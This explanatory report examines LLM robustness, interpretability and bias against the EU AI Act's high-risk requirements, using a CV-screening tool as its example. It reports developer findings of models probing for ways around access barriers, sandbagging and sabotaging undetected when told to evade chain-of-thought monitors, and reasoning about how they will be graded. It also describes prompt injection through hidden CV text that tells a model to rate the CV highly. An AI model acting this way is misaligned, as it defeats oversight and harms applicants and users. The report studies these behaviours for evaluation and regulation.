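# Robustness, interpretability and bias in large language models: the documented limits and what they mean for the regulation of high-risk AI

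## Language models and what the law asks of high-risk systems

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People use them to write letters and software and to answer questions, and companies build them into products that sort job applications, summarise medical notes or help decide who gets a loan.

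Developers and researchers have documented three weaknesses in large language models (LLMs) that persist even as the models become more capable. LLMs can handle the same case differently on different occasions, it is hard to find out why they produced a particular output, and they can treat groups of people differently without good reason. These weaknesses matter more to a job applicant whose CV is ranked by an LLM than to someone who wants help with a birthday speech.

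The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) sorts AI systems by risk. It bans nine practices, requires some systems only to disclose that they are AI, and sets no rules for most software. Its strictest rules for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools that rank CVs. Whether an LLM can satisfy those rules depends on its specific weaknesses and on exactly what the rules require.

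### How a language model produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits the input into tokens and turns them into numbers. The network then puts these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, using billions of values that it acquired in training (its parameters), and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

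p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the "temperature", a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

Suppose an LLM has to rate a CV in one word, and the only likely answers are "strong", "adequate" and "weak", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so two runs on the same CV will produce the same word only about 51% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and two runs agree about 77% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the top-scoring token.

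Even then, identical answers are not certain. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the total. A server that handles many users' requests together may vary that order, which can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a small early difference can lead to the opposite conclusion. Current models usually write out long intermediate working, also token by token, before they answer, and a single CV score may depend on thousands of draws.

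This procedure does not check statements against facts. Training favours likely text, and later text that human or automatic graders prefer, so a model can fluently present a falsehood as fact, which is usually called hallucination. The model's calculations also do not provide a reason for its output in the ordinary sense, because none of its billions of parameters is labelled with a concept such as "years of experience".

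### The model and the system around it

Employers rarely use a model on its own; they usually use a product that a software firm has built on top of one. The firm writes standing instructions, such as to score each CV from 1 to 10 against the job description. It adds a search function that finds relevant documents, perhaps the employer's hiring policy, and puts passages from them into the model's input. It may also connect tools such as a calendar or an applicant database. To use a tool, the model outputs a command in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries it out. The firm also sets the temperature, where the model allows it, and designs the screen that the recruiter sees.

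All of this can change the output even when the model stays the same. Developers also replace the model underneath a product while keeping the product's name and interface. A test of a model is therefore only indirect evidence about a hiring tool built on it.

The AI Act also distinguishes AI systems from models. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The high-risk rules apply to systems in this sense. LLMs themselves fall under a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that these include OpenAI's GPTs, Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral.

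The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. In the hiring example, the LLM's developer is the model's provider, the software firm is the system's provider, and the employer is the deployer. Dividing duties between the two providers is a separate difficulty.

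### The three limits in a CV-screening tool

Imagine a tool that scores every applicant and shows the recruiter the top twenty.

*Robustness* is how well a system maintains its performance when inputs, wording or conditions change. If a tool lowers an applicant's score from 8 to 6 because she submitted the same facts in a two-column layout, it is not robust to formatting. *Consistency* is a narrower property, the degree to which a system gives the same answer when it is given the same case again. A tool that gives everyone a 5 is consistent but useless, so consistency is no substitute for accuracy.

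*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. If a rejected job applicant asks a hiring tool why, it may write that she lacks project-management experience. But the model generated that explanation token by token, like any other text, and a gap in her employment history may actually have lowered her score. An explanation's *faithfulness* is how far it matches the real cause. The European Commission's public overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives the example of hiring, where it is hard to tell whether a system put someone at an unfair disadvantage if nobody can find out why it decided as it did.

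*Bias* is a systematic difference in how a system treats or describes groups of people. Researchers can look for it with a counterfactual test, for example by changing only the name on a CV from one typical of men to one typical of women and comparing the scores. Because an LLM may score even an unchanged CV differently on a second run, a difference within one pair doesn't establish bias. Researchers need many pairs, or many runs of each, to distinguish a gap between groups from random variation. This inconsistency can hide bias, and a person who receives a low score because of it may mistake it for bias.

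### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 of the Act makes a system high-risk in either of two ways.

One route is product safety. The system must be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, under the EU laws listed in Annex I, which cover lifts, toys and medical devices among others. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. An LLM application that suggests diagnoses, for example, would be high-risk if the medical-device rules required such an assessment. Amendments of July 2026 narrowed this route. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, a component that serves only user assistance, convenience or similar purposes does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A chatbot that explains a lift's manual to the building manager should normally not count as one. For a second group of products,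 which includes cars, aircraft, trains and now machinery, the high-risk requirements apply only through each sector's own legislation.

Most LLM applications that become high-risk will do so by the other route, Annex III. It covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential services, such as public benefits, credit, and life and health insurance
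- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Within each area, only the uses that the annex names count as high-risk. For employment, these include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

The fullest guide to both routes is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively,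 but national supervisors will probably use them as a starting point.

Under Annex III, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Keeping a human in the loop does not change the classification. In its draft, the European Commission treats a tool that ranks candidates or sorts them into "high fit" and "low fit" as high-risk even where recruiters may override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. The Commission adds that such a tool could rank candidates of one gender, or candidates with disabilities, lower.

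An Annex III system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider has to show that the system does one of four limited things: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or performs a preparatory task for an assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, documents it and registers the system. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which CV scoring seems to do almost by definition. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work.

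The Commission's hiring examples draw fine distinctions between products that could all use the same LLM. Software that recognises the information in CVs and files it in a searchable database is exempt, and so is software that schedules interviews. (The draft describes the database tool as performing a narrow procedural task but cites the point on preparatory tasks, presumably by mistake.) A tool that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter has already fixed the requirements, but high-risk if it comes up with the required qualifications itself. A tool that helps a candidate polish her own CV falls outside Annex III altogether.

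Formatting and filtering are harder to separate with LLMs than with older software. A program that converts CVs into a standard format leaves the facts unchanged, but an LLM that writes a three-line summary has to omit most of them, and a recruiter who reads only summaries will shortlist on what remains. The European Commission regards analysis that influences access to later stages as filtering in practice, so such a summariser is probably high-risk, even if it is labelled as something more modest. The Commission also assesses linked components together, including AI agents that work together, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a ranking tool into parts that look harmless.

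General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because their providers offer them for almost any use. In its draft, the European Commission proposes that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing shows the assistant sorting job applicants. This reading is bold because the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies. The draft itself excludes foreseeable misuse from intended purpose, yet it includes foreseeable uses that the provider failed to rule out. The Court may or may not agree. If the reading stands, it gives providers a strong reason to write clear exclusions. Employers would then often have to take on the provider's duties, since anyone who turns a general assistant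 that is not high-risk into a tool for ranking applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

### What Articles 9 to 15 require

Seven articles contain the substantive requirements. Under Article 16, the provider of the high-risk system owes them.

| Article | Requirement in brief |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find, assess and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
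| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing, and look for and counter biases in it |
| 11, technical documentation | Document before sale how the system meets the requirements, and keep the file up to date |
| 12, record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs relevant events automatically |
| 13, transparency | Enable deployers to interpret the output, and tell them the system's accuracy and known limitations |
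| 14, human oversight | Enable people to understand, monitor, override and stop the system, and to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of all three and keep it up throughout the system's life |

Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the instructions for use and assigning competent people to oversight. Some must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation on a template for that assessment in November. A separate article gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation.

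The wording is less strict on LLMs than a summary suggests. No article requires a system to give the same answer twice. Article 15 requires consistent performance, which a provider could plausibly read as an accuracy level that holds steady over time, and Article 9 refers to "probabilistic thresholds", so the legislature evidently expected systems to be wrong sometimes. But Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, which is hard to reconcile with an LLM that scores the same CV differently on every run.

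The requirements on interpretability are weaker still. Deployers must be able to interpret an output and use it appropriately, but the instructions have to describe the system's capacity to explain its output only "where applicable". The text does not require providers to know what happens inside the model. Article 10 addresses bias by regulating the data rather than the results, although the technical documentation must report the system's accuracy for particular groups and the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts.

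All seven articles depend heavily on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently". The Act largely leaves the practical meaning of these words to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. Most of these standards are unfinished.

### The timetable after July 2026

None of these requirements applies yet. Under the original Act, they would have applied from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), postponed these dates to **2 December 2027** and **2 August 2028** respectively. The European Parliament notes that the delay in writing standards was one reason for the postponement.

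Published accounts of the amendment give different dates. The Parliament's page gives 29 May 2026 as the day the Council and Parliament adopted it, but the regulation's title gives 8 July, as does *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Some pages still wrongly give August 2026 as the start for high-risk systems, perhaps because that remains the Act's general date of application.

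The rules are more lenient for systems already in use. A CV-ranking tool that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. It is unclear whether replacing the LLM inside a product counts as a significant design change, and the answer could determine how long the exemption lasts.

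### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence about the three limits comes from different kinds of work. Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and known weaknesses. They have access that nobody else has, but they also choose what to publish. Mathematicians have proved that certain kinds of systems cannot avoid certain errors or satisfy certain fairness conditions at the same time. These proofs do not go out of date, but they apply to a real product only to the extent that their assumptions hold for it.

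Laboratory tests can isolate a cause, as when a researcher changes only the name on a CV. Their usual weakness is that they differ from practice. Many test a bare model on artificial cases, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results appear. Unlike model tests, trials with recruiters, doctors or other users measure whether the person in charge notices a bad output, and Article 14 depends on that person.

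Court cases, audits and incident reports concern systems in actual use and, sometimes, people they harmed. These sources include only what somebody noticed and recorded, so they can show that a failure happens but seldom how often. Reviews of benchmarks examine whether each one measures the ability it is named for. Surveys of experts are the least direct evidence and help mainly where measurements are missing or conflict.

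## What developers disclose about their own models

The provider of a CV-screening tool usually cannot inspect the LLM that the tool runs on, so the obvious place to start is the developer's system card. Developers write these cards partly for such providers. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind hoped that more information about training data and intended uses would help others build more robust and responsible products on the model.

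The large American developers organise their disclosures differently. OpenAI publishes one long card per model and adds to it later. Anthropic covers Claude Fable and Claude Mythos in one card because they are the same model with different safeguards (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Google publishes a model card and, for its newest large model, a separate safety report.

Much of what developers disclose about their models concerns catastrophic risks. The first ninety pages of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) cover safeguards, weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and none of their headings mentions factual errors or bias between groups. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) turns to biological weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement straight after its introductory sections. The developers have good reasons to put these risks first, but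 someone building a hiring tool has to look elsewhere in the documents for the information she needs, and some of it is missing.

The cards also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and the one for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after ten weeks. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists four versions of its cheaper Flash model, from 3.5 to 3.8, dated between 19 May and 2 September. A provider that must keep a technical file current under Article 11 could be citing a superseded model before it finishes its own tests.

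A model's card may change after it is published. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected the health scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because it had set up the original tests wrongly. Any technical file that still contains the original scores is now wrong. The card's change log at least makes the correction visible, whereas Google DeepMind's index gives only one date for each card.

### Factual errors

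OpenAI tests for hallucination with ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones.

OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use and are not a measure of the model's general error rate. The hallucination test may also favour newer models, depending on which models produced the flagged errors. Tests built from earlier models' failures tend to have this effect, and OpenAI acknowledges it for another of its tests, where it wrote the prompts to defeat older models.

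Another OpenAI test is closer to how companies use LLMs. OpenAI gives the model a task that requires a search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the final answer fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A hiring tool that is meant to look up the employer's policy before scoring a CV could fail in the same way, and the recruiter would see a normal-looking score. OpenAI ran this test without the standing instructions it normally gives the model to discourage such behaviour.

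Anthropic uses question sets with known answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card for the older Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from ECLeKTic, a test in twelve languages. The questions are deliberately hard and come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google compiled the set. The model answered 12.1% of them wrongly and replied "unsure" to 55.2%.

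How good that is depends on the denominator. If all the remaining answers were right, the model got 32.7% of the questions correct. Its error rate is then:

- 12% of all questions
- 27% of the questions that it tried to answer (12.1 out of 44.8)
- 18% of the questions that it did not get right (12.1 out of 67.3)

All three are legitimate, and published "hallucination rates" do not always use the same one. The second is probably the most informative for an employer, because it shows how far to trust an answer the model has given. But if a product requires the model to score every applicant from 1 to 10, the model cannot answer "unsure", and none of the three figures measures what it does in that case.

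How often models abstain also changes between versions. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 that the model abstains less on factual questions and therefore gives both more right and more wrong answers. A developer could truthfully advertise the change as an improvement in accuracy, but a provider whose users act on wrong answers might prefer the older model.

### Misleading input

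OpenAI's card has a chapter called "Robustness", but the word has a narrower meaning there than in Article 15 of the AI Act. The chapter covers deliberate attacks: attempts to talk the model into giving harmful help, and "prompt injection", in which someone plants instructions that the model follows against the user's wishes. For example, a job applicant could hide a sentence in her CV, in white text on a white background, telling the model to rate it highly.

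OpenAI tests resistance to prompt injection with an automated attacker. The share of indirect injections, where the planted instruction sits in a document or web page, that the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The security firm Gray Swan also tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 selected attacks in coding, tool use and computer use. With fifteen attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5% of cases, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

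Part of the difference between 99.79% and 8.5% comes from how attempts are counted. If an attack succeeds 0.21% of the time and attempts are independent, fifteen attempts give about a 3% chance of at least one success. The rest of the difference presumably reflects harder attacks and different scenarios. At a 0.21% success rate, about two in a thousand CVs with hidden instructions would still get through, though this is only an illustration because neither test used CVs. The attacks in Gray Swan's test aimed at conspicuous harm, such as stealing data or making payments, whereas an applicant only needs to move her score from 6 to 8. A model that refuses to make a payment may still raise a score in response to a flattering sentence.

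Harmless variation gets less attention than deliberate misuse. In the table of contents of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, the robustness chapter has no heading for changes in layout or wording, or for giving the model the same case twice. These omissions are unsurprising in a document about misuse, but they matter for a hiring tool, because nearly all applicants are honest and nearly all CVs look different.

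The card gives more detail on systems that act through tools. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software, gave them ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data. It then repeated the test with a written policy on when the model should ask for approval.

| Unintended outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
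|---|---|---|
| Overall, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Overall, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Leaked data, without the policy | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data, with the policy | 8.8% | 4.5% |

A page of instructions removed more than half of the older model's failures, so a provider that writes different instructions should expect better or worse results. The instructions made little difference overall for the newer model, and its rate of leaked data rose slightly. The table gives no margins of error, so readers cannot tell whether that increase is due to chance.

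### What a score leaves out

OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of attack tests and notes that a decline on hateful images was not statistically significant, but it doesn't report uncertainty for all its results.

In one test, an automatic reviewer blocked an action and OpenAI observed whether the model tried to get round the block. GPT-6 Astra never did, but OpenAI cautions that this result does not show that the model will respect every restriction. Even 300 independent trials without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%. A related test provides stronger evidence for that caution. When the barrier was an access-denied message or a similar warning from the software environment, which a person would treat in the same way as the reviewer's block, GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

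The choice of benchmark can matter as much as the model. Health is the part of OpenAI's card that comes closest to a high-risk use, since an LLM that suggests diagnoses could fall under the medical-device route. HealthBench grades answers to health questions against lists of criteria, and OpenAI reports four variants of it. After the September correction, GPT-6 Astra scored as follows, out of 100:

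| Variant | Score |
|---|---|
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 36.6 |

A vendor could accurately quote the figure of 95.5 in a sales brochure. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional, which concerns clinicians' work, and thinks that differences between leading models on ordinary HealthBench are close to being mostly noise.

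Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI also adjusts the scores for length. On the Professional variant, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its raw score of 68.2 loses about 3.5 points and becomes 64.7. The adjustment seems sensible, but another developer that reports raw scores would look better even if its model were no better. None of these scores is a percentage of correct diagnoses, so a device maker could not use one as a measure of diagnostic accuracy.

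### Bias tests

Anthropic's cards contain more on bias than OpenAI's. The first nine chapters of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card cover safety, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitoring of the model's reasoning, but have no heading for bias between groups. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 has a section on bias that includes political even-handedness and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ).

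BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Some questions are ambiguous. For example, a short text might mention a young and an old applicant, followed by a question about which of them struggles with computers, when the text gives no evidence either way. The right answer is that there is not enough information, and a model that picks the old applicant has relied on a stereotype. In the other version of the question, the text states who struggles, so the model can find the answer there.

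*Section 8* of the online summary of the Mythos Preview card gives that model's scores. The model answered every ambiguous question correctly and had a bias score of 0.01%. It correctly answered 84.6% of the questions whose text contained the answer, down from 90.9% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

The drop deserves more attention than the perfect score. One likely explanation is that the model has learned to answer "not enough information" whenever a question mentions a group, even when the question provides the information. The scores alone are not enough to confirm this. But if it is true, a test designed to detect prejudice has rewarded evasion. A model that behaves this way could fail to credit an applicant with a disability for qualifications plainly listed on her CV.

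BBQ also differs greatly from the task a hiring tool performs. It gives the model an explicit choice between people, and an LLM trained to avoid stereotypes is most likely to be careful in that situation. A screening tool scores one CV at a time. A model with a near-zero BBQ score could still score men's and women's CVs half a point apart on average, which could decide who reaches the top twenty without the model ever producing a sentence that looks prejudiced.

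The political test has little to do with hiring, but it illustrates a problem with compound scores. Mythos Preview was even-handed in 94.5% of cases, against 97.4% for Opus 4.6. It mentioned opposing views slightly more often but declined to answer far more often, in 13.5% of cases against 4.0%. The refusals were spread evenly across the political spectrum, but most customers would not want equal treatment achieved by refusing more requests.

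### The model's written reasoning

"Chain of thought" is developers' term for the steps a model writes out before its answer. It is the nearest thing to a readable record of how the model reached its output, and OpenAI uses automatic monitors to search it for signs of misconduct.

OpenAI reports that the chain of thought has become less useful for monitoring its models. GPT-6 Astra can control what it writes there better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When instructed to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected and could sometimes carry out certain acts of sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It stresses that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and concludes that developers need auditing methods that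 do not depend on the chain of thought.

This weakens one of the card's favourable findings. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's work on more than 54,000 of its own employees' coding tasks and found about half as many serious flags for misconduct as with GPT-5.6 Sol. It identified misconduct by having a judge read the chain of thought. If the newer model reveals less there, the judge may have missed more of its misconduct, and the actual reduction may be smaller. Other tests in the card, including the one with simulated workplaces, count actions directly and also show large improvements, which is a reason not to dismiss the result.

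Models may also recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its scores will overstate how well it behaves in normal use. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the answer instead of about the task. After publication, OpenAI revised the card to emphasise that its measurements cover only the metagaming that the model writes down.

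The monitors look for sabotage and deception. OpenAI does not present the chain of thought as an explanation of why one applicant scored 6 and another 8, so the card does not support providers showing recruiters the model's written reasoning as an explanation.

### When outsiders check a disclosure

Developers have an interest in how their results look, so the problems they admit are more convincing than the favorable results they report. OpenAI, for example, had little to gain from reporting that its newest model was harder to monitor. An outside check can make favorable results more convincing, and Anthropic has allowed an unusually thorough one.

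Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The evaluation group METR examined this claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

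METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's check supported the published conclusion but weakened the published reasons for it. A reader with only the public report could not have discovered this.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's latest card, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low. He objects, however, that Anthropic does not make clear which score on its biological tests would have triggered stricter measures. Anthropic collects a lot of data and then makes an overall judgement. Mowshowitz thinks that most of these judgements turn out well, but for a high-risk system the procedure would not satisfy Article 9, which requires thresholds to be set in advance.

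The same commentary quotes a finding of Anthropic's, from a chapter on biological threats, that is also useful to ordinary providers. In an exercise with expert teams, Claude Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it cited work of only shallow relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were. Most participants nevertheless said that they could not have completed the task in the time available without it. Experts can thus depend on a model that judges poorly what matters, which is a concern when such a model is used to rank people.

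### What a provider can use

A provider can put some of these disclosures directly into its technical documentation if it also records the model version and the date of the card. It can use most of the measurements only as reasons to run tests.

| Subject | What a system card can supply | What the provider must test |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Known kinds of error, and how the model compares with its predecessor | Error rates on the product's own task, in each language it supports |
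| Attacks | Resistance to known types of planted instruction | Hidden instructions in the documents that the product will receive |
| Robustness and consistency | Little beyond attacks | Changes in layout and wording, and repeated runs of the same case |
| Bias | Results on stereotypes, where the developer publishes them | Differences in scores or decisions between groups |
| Explanations | Warnings about the limits of the written reasoning | Whether the reasons shown to users match what changed the output |
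| Human oversight | Known failures that users should watch for | Whether users notice those failures in the finished product |

Providers have particular difficulty documenting training data. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says only that it used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. That is not enough to judge whether the data adequately represent older applicants or speakers of Maltese. A provider can document the data it uses to test its own product and any data it uses to train the model further, but it has to leave the rest to the model's developer.

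A provider must read the developer's usage terms as well as the model card. The terms determine whether the provider may use the model for hiring, however good its scores are, but permission does not show that the model is fit for that use.

When the developer releases a new version, a provider can use the new card to decide which tests to repeat first. If the new model abstains less, for example, the provider could start with questions that the old version declined to answer. But it can't assume that results it doesn't retest still hold, since accuracy can fall from one model to another, as Claude's did on BBQ.

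## Mathematical limits on accuracy and fairness

Unlike a test result, a proof applies to any new model that meets its assumptions. Proofs about fairness show that an imperfect tool usually cannot treat two groups equally by every reasonable measure at once. Other proofs concern false statements, and researchers disagree about whether these proofs show that hallucination is inevitable.

### When groups differ in their base rates

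The fairness theorems came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both were right. Because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed, a tool that was equally reliable for both had to have different error rates for each.

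The same conflict can arise in hiring. Suppose a tool selects or rejects each applicant, and the employer can later establish who was really qualified. Four quantities then describe how the tool performs within a group:

- the base rate (p), the share of the group that is qualified
- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of selected applicants who are qualified
- the false-negative rate (FNR), the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects
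- the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects

*Predictive parity* means that groups have the same PPV, and *error-rate balance* means that they have the same FPR and the same FNR. *Statistical parity* means that the tool selects the same share of each group, regardless of how many people in the group are qualified.

Chouldechova's argument rests on one identity:

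FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates (FPRs) must differ. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN are qualified, and the tool selects pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every qualified person it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people. The FPR is the number of unqualified people selected divided by the (1 − p)N unqualified people in the group, so it changes with p when PPV and FNR are fixed.

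Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from group A are qualified, but 30 of 100 from group B. In both groups, the tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants, and 80% of those it selects are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified and selected | 12 | 6 |
| False-positive rate | 12/40 = 30% | 6/70 = 8.6% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 30% |

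An unqualified applicant from group A is three and a half times as likely to be selected as one from group B. In hiring, such a false positive benefits the applicant, who gets an undeserved interview. In a criminal court, a false positive can mean a longer sentence, so the same disparity harms the group with the higher base rate.

The provider can equalise the false-positive rates, but another measure then becomes unequal. It could select 21 unqualified people from group B instead of 6, raising that group's FPR to 30%. Only 24 of the 45 people selected from B (53%) would be qualified, against 80% from A, and a recruiter who noticed would have a reason to discount B's candidates. Alternatively, the provider could keep the PPV at 80% and lower A's FPR to 8.6%, but the tool would select only about 14 of A's 60 qualified applicants.

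Equal selection rates also lead to wrong decisions. If the tool selects 45 people from each group, it rejects at least 15 qualified people from A and selects at least 15 unqualified people from B, even if it perfectly identifies who is qualified.

This matters more when the gap in base rates is larger. If 32 people in group A were qualified instead of 60, the false-positive rates would be 9.4% and 8.6%, a difference few people would call unfair. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and FNR had been equal for both groups, the false-positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The real gap was wider, partly because the tool missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

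The one exception is a tool that never selects an unqualified person. Its FPR is zero in both groups, and its PPV and FNR can also be equal. But if it misses a fifth of the qualified people in each group, 23% of the people it rejects from group A are qualified, against 8% from group B. A rejection is therefore weaker evidence that someone is unqualified in group A than in group B.

### The same conflict with scores

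Many hiring tools produce scores instead of decisions. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) treats a score as a probability and sets three conditions. The scores must be calibrated, so that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 are qualified. The average score of qualified people must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of unqualified people.

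The core of their proof takes only a few lines. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x the average score of unqualified people. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

This gives x = 1.5 × (1 − y) for group A and x = 0.43 × (1 − y) for group B. Both equations can hold for the same x and y only if y is 1 and x is 0, meaning the tool predicts perfectly. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and the conditions no longer conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

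The theorem applies regardless of how the scores are produced. It covers both an LLM that samples its answers at random and a committee of human recruiters, so replacing the software with people does not avoid this limit. Deleting names from CVs does not avoid it either, because the proof applies even if the tool has no information about which group an applicant belongs to.

For the same reason, a provider cannot use the theorem to excuse every gap between groups. The theorem does not force a tool to give the same CV a lower score under a woman's name, so it does not explain that fault when it occurs. A tool can pass this counterfactual test, giving every CV the same score under a man's or a woman's name, and still have unequal error rates.

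The weakest assumption is that each prediction can be compared with a correct answer. An employer usually learns how well people work only if it hires them, and a court learns about arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and requiring equal positive predictive value (PPV) would carry that part into the ratings. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

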